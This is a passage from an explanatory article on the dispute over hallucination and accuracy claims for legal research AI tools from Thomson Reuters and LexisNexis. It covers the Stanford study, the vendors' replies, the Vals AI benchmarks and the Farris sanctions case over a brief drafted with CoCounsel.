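None of these sets is a true sample of what Practical Law covers, and few of the study's questions resemble the how-to requests that Thomson Reuters had in mind. Perhaps the closest are the ten on the local rules of federal trial courts. One is about how many days' notice a party in southern Indiana must give the other parties before serving a subpoena on someone outside the case. A practicing lawyer might well expect a how-to library to help with that, but the tool gave no accurate answers to these ten questions. Seven answers were incomplete and three were hallucinated. A Practical Law subscriber could check further by searching the library for each question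 in the half of the dataset that the researchers released, then comparing the error rates for questions the library covers and those it doesn't.

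## The dispute over accuracy claims for legal AI, 2024 to 2026

In the Stanford study, Magesh and colleagues tested vendors' claims about hallucination as well as particular products. LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and Casetext, a legal AI company that Thomson Reuters bought in August 2023, had all told lawyers that they had largely or entirely dealt with the problem. The researchers called such claims overstated and complained that vendors often left "hallucination" undefined. Much of the later argument was about what the word means.

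### What vendors meant by "hallucination"

*“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), on the legal research site LLRX, reprinted the claims the researchers had collected. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext said its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content and on checks that kept answers "grounded in good law", meaning law that no court has overturned. Mike Dahn's remark that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" was also about Westlaw.

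One of the study's examples shows how much the definition of hallucination matters. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool answered with *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 case from a federal court in Virginia. The case exists, but Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, which is not particularly notable.

If hallucination means inventing a source, this answer contains no hallucination, and LexisNexis's promise about citations holds. If Westlaw's tool had given the same answer, Dahn's claim would have held too, and so would the claim about good law, as long as no court had overruled the case. Casetext's claim is harder to defend, because saying that Wilgarten wrote the opinion is making up a fact, unless "make up" covers only text with no source behind it. Under the study's definition, the answer is a hallucination whichever company's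 tool gives it, because it contains a false statement.

Thomson Reuters used the narrow meaning. LawNext reported that, in the interview the researchers quoted, Dahn went on to say that with RAG the company did not often see "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". In June 2024 the company told Artificial Lawyer in written answers (*Thomson Reuters*, 2024) that it had "traditionally tested for and termed hallucinations to be fabrications by the system". It said it rarely saw these in Westlaw's tool but conceded that all language models hallucinate, even with RAG.

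Some errors count as hallucinations even under the narrow meaning. In the researchers' tests, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules as making certain deadlines jurisdictional, which would mean that a court has no power to hear a late claim. If such inventions are rare, they are consistent with "nearly zero" hallucinations, but not with avoiding them altogether.

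The study cannot settle Casetext's claim, because the researchers did not test CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters told Artificial Lawyer that AI-Assisted Research "leverages innovation in Casetext" but contains none of CoCounsel's technology.

### LexisNexis's reply

Jeffrey Pfeifer, the chief product officer of LexisNexis's legal business, told LawNext that the company's own analysis indicated a much lower hallucination rate. He said the researchers had "taken a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination", but said the company valued their framework. He also stressed the word "linked". A link lets the user open the source, and LexisNexis could not validate a citation that has no link. A link is helpful, but it only shows that the source exists.

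Pfeifer also pointed out that LexisNexis had released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, and said it addressed many of the problems. The researchers had finished their tests by then, so the study can't show whether it did.

LexisNexis used the study in its marketing, telling customers that Lexis+ AI "significantly outperforms" Ask Practical Law AI and gives accurate answers at more than three times the rate. The ratio is correct, but the two tools do different jobs. On the same page, the company said its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". It also reused, almost word for word, a sentence the researchers had quoted, but changed "100% hallucination-free" to "100% authority-backed". The new wording is easier to defend because a wrong answer can still cite a genuine authority.

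### The claim of 90% accuracy

Responding to the Westlaw retest in a June 2024 post for Thomson Reuters, Dahn wrote that internal testing showed AI-Assisted Research to be about 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it". The study had put the tool's accuracy at 42%. The company had tested the tool on hundreds of real-world research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a third, more senior lawyer settled any disagreements. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) noted that the company had little choice but to dispute the study's figure because its customers are lawyers.

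Dahn suggested that the researchers had used types of question that the company "very rarely or never" sees. He is probably right that few customers ask about fictional judges, but the mix of questions is unlikely to explain the whole gap. AI-Assisted Research accurately answered only 11 of the study's 20 questions about well-known rules, which are very ordinary legal questions. The margin of error on so few questions is wide, roughly 33% to 77%, but 90% is still well above that range.

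Another possible reason is the definition of an accurate answer, which was strict in the study. More lenient ways of counting raise the score of AI-Assisted Research on the same 202 questions:

| What counts as a success | Score |
|---|---|
| Accurate answers, out of all 202 | 42% |
| Accurate answers, out of the 151 responsive ones | 56% |
| Any answer without a hallucination, out of all 202 | 67% |

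None of these figures comes close to 90%. To reach 90% of the responsive answers, graders would have had to pass 51 of the 66 that the researchers labeled as hallucinated. Graders might have passed many of those answers. Thomson Reuters told Artificial Lawyer that it considers the "overall helpfulness" of an answer and the potential harm of any inaccuracy, and that its tool's errors frequently appear next to the right answer. A grader who forgives one wrong sentence in a long, mostly correct answer will report a much higher score than the researchers, who did not forgive such errors.

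The company's grading was more careful than the study's in one respect, because two lawyers graded every answer and not just a sample. But the researchers released half of their data, while Thomson Reuters described its test and released no data, so outsiders can't check how the company chose its questions, whether it counted a refusal as accurate, or how often the two lawyers disagreed. When Artificial Lawyer asked whether it would publish its tests, the company pointed to early talks about a consortium, possibly including Stanford, to develop shared benchmarks.

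In any case, the 90% figure is for Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters offered no equivalent for Ask Practical Law AI in either statement.

### How much harm the errors do

Two months later, Dahn (2024) argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that the error rate was the wrong thing to focus on. He began by asking people to replace the word "hallucination" with "errors", because customers will worry at least as much about a real case that is wrong for their question as about an invented one. The researchers had a similar reason for defining "hallucination" broadly, but Dahn's company had explained seven weeks earlier that it used the narrow definition.

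He then sorted errors by the harm they do:

- **A wrong reference in a correct answer** does little harm, in his view, because a researcher who opens the source will see that it does not support the statement.
- **A wrong statement in an otherwise correct answer** is often obvious, for example when five paragraphs say the law is X and one says it is Y.
- **An entirely wrong answer** is more dangerous because nothing in it looks odd. Dahn admitted that reading the cited sources doesn't always reveal the problem. He called these answers "quite rare" in the company's testing but gave no rate.

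He recommended that lawyers read the primary law before relying on an AI answer, as they already do with treatises and journal articles, which can also be out of date or omit an exception. Even if errors fell to 1%, he wrote, lawyers would still have to check every answer, since they can't know in advance which ones are wrong.

The arithmetic supports him. If errors are independent, a lawyer who relies on 50 unchecked answers with a 1% error rate has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of encountering at least one error. At a 10% error rate, the chance is over 99%. Customers had by then asked AI-Assisted Research more than 1.5 million questions, so even a 1% rate would have meant about 15,000 answers with errors.

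Magesh and colleagues disagree with Dahn about how easily lawyers catch errors that involve real sources. In the version of the study that LawNext quoted, they call these errors "potentially more dangerous than fabricating a case outright" because they are subtler. A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real one to find that it doesn't say what the tool claims. The researchers also argue that checking every statement uses up much of the time the tool is supposed to save. Dahn replies that a tool is still worthwhile if it shortens research overall or brings up issues a lawyer would have missed, and he quotes customer testimonials that it "saves hours". A fair test would time lawyers on the same problems with and without the tool, including the time they spend checking.

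Ask Practical Law AI's answer about federal tort claims is close to the kind Dahn considers most dangerous, because it contains no contradiction that would alert the reader. The tool's answers also take an extra step to check, since a lawyer who follows Dahn's advice has to go through the cited practice note to reach the statute or case.

### Independent tests and who took part

Dahn expected outside benchmarks to show that every product makes some errors. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, has since published two reports on legal tools. The first, from February 2025, compared four products with human lawyers on seven tasks, such as summarizing documents and analyzing transcripts. One of the products was CoCounsel, by then Thomson Reuters's name for its general AI assistant. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, Thomson Reuters entered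 CoCounsel in four of the tasks. CoCounsel beat the lawyers in all four and had the highest average score of any product across them.

CoCounsel's average score was 79.5%, which Thomson Reuters promotes in *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*. These were tasks such as summarizing a document the user already has, so the scores are weak evidence of how well CoCounsel finds the law and no evidence about Ask Practical Law AI.

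LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from every task except legal research, which Vals AI kept for a separate report. That report, published in October 2025, included neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters. Both companies told LawNext that they had not opted in but did not say why (*Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). A third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication and said the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools.

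Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) therefore compares ChatGPT with three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, with model answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing which product it came from. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 71%. For citing relevant and valid sources, the legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average. Scores were 14 points lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction's law. Legal AI tools had similar trouble in 2024 with disagreements between appeals courts.

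Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, so its published scores may be higher than those of the market as a whole. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. The Vals report has no updated research scores for Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis to compare with the Stanford figures.

### The claim of "over 95% accuracy"

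Thomson Reuters has since published a higher figure. Its article *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom* says that professional-grade AI built on databases like Westlaw and Practical Law offers "over 95% accuracy", compared with 60% to 70% for public AI tools in legal research. The article is undated, but the company wrote it after two federal judges told Senator Chuck Grassley that their staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity to draft rulings the judges later withdrew, so it dates from October 2025 or later.

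The company cites no test for either figure. It doesn't say which product it measured, which questions it used, or what it counted as accurate, so a reader can't tell whether 95% is an improvement on the 2024 figure of 90% or measures something else. The figure for public tools is also hard to reconcile with Vals AI's report, in which ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products. And because the company names Practical Law in its claim, a subscriber could easily think the claim covers Ask Practical Law AI, which was accurate on 20% of the Stanford questions.

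Thomson Reuters' *Hallucinations Report 2026* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that general-purpose tools are "much more likely" than professional ones to hallucinate or give incorrect answers. The Stanford results support this claim for the company's two tools only if the rate is calculated as a share of all questions, not just those the tools answered.

### *United States v. Farris*

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with errors in a CoCounsel draft in *United States v. Farris* (2026), decided on April 3. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer in Kentucky, was appealing a client's sentence in a drug case. He told the court that a staff member had uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and that he had then worked on the draft for six hours. He filed the main brief on October 21, 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572*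 (2026). The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

The brief cited real authorities, but three of its quotations do not appear in the sources it gave for them. It also misstated two earlier decisions. It said the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed a longer sentence based on the defendant's role, when the court had upheld it. It relied on *United States v. Anthony* as a case where nobody showed that the defendant supervised others, although that defendant had conceded that he did.

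Howe argued that he was unfamiliar with the program but accepted full responsibility. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to officials who could discipline him. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

The judges wrote that citing real authorities "does not absolve" the lawyer, because the false quotations and misleading arguments still reached the court. A lawyer therefore cannot use the narrow definition of hallucination as a defense. Citing Magesh and colleagues, the judges also warned that even tools from trusted legal technology providers can be inaccurate.

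The case is weak evidence of how often CoCounsel makes mistakes. It concerns one lawyer's briefs, and the court relied on Howe's admission that the AI had produced the errors and did not examine the software's original draft. The product was also a drafting tool that Howe's office acquired in August 2025, not the question-answering tool that the researchers tested in 2024.

The judges did not consider whether Thomson Reuters bore any responsibility. The LLRX article carries no response from the company, although its author, who also wrote about *Farris*, offered to post one. After an earlier California case over invented citations, Assie (2025), in *AI in Legal*, wrote for Thomson Reuters that the company's investigation had found no evidence that CoCounsel or Westlaw was the source. He added that any AI system may produce inaccuracies.

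Statements like that one, and the warnings inside the products, would probably help the company if a customer accused it of overstating its tools' reliability. The ambiguity of the claims would probably help too, because the customer would have to show that a statement such as "we avoid hallucinations" was false, and that depends on which definition of hallucination applies. A specific figure such as 95% is riskier for a vendor because a customer could ask to see the test behind it.

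### Thomson Reuters's newer safeguards and tests

Later in April 2026, Thomson Reuters began to describe its next version of CoCounsel Legal as "fiduciary-grade". A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act in another person's interests. Artificial Lawyer's *Next Gen CoCounsel To Offer ‘Fiduciary-Grade’ Legal AI* (2026) reported that the product keeps a "citation ledger" of the sources it retrieves during a session and can cite only those. The company said this was already available to existing customers and would be extended.

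A ledger like this should prevent invented cases, but it would not by itself prevent answers that contradict the page they cite, as most of Ask Practical Law AI's published errors did.

The company says its internal testing now looks for such mismatches. *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) describes CoCoBench, a set of several hundred attorney-written tasks for testing CoCounsel. The evaluation covers what the system cited, where it found the source and whether the source supports the claim. The last check is essentially the study's test for misgrounded answers. The post includes no scores. In August, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) described a review in which experienced attorneys assessed CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks from the set. The next version went on general release that month. Thomson Reuters (2026) announced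 it together with a tool that writes first drafts of briefs, the kind of work for which Howe had used CoCounsel.

The company also tested its own language model, Thomson, on 53 legal research questions. Hron and Schwarz (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, explain that other language models graded the answers, extracting each claim and checking whether the cited source supported it. The company had calibrated these models' scores against those of human experts. Thomson scored higher than leading general models on both completeness and support for its claims. However, Thomson could search Westlaw and Practical Law, while its competitors could search only the open web, so its lead may be due more to its sources than to the model itself.
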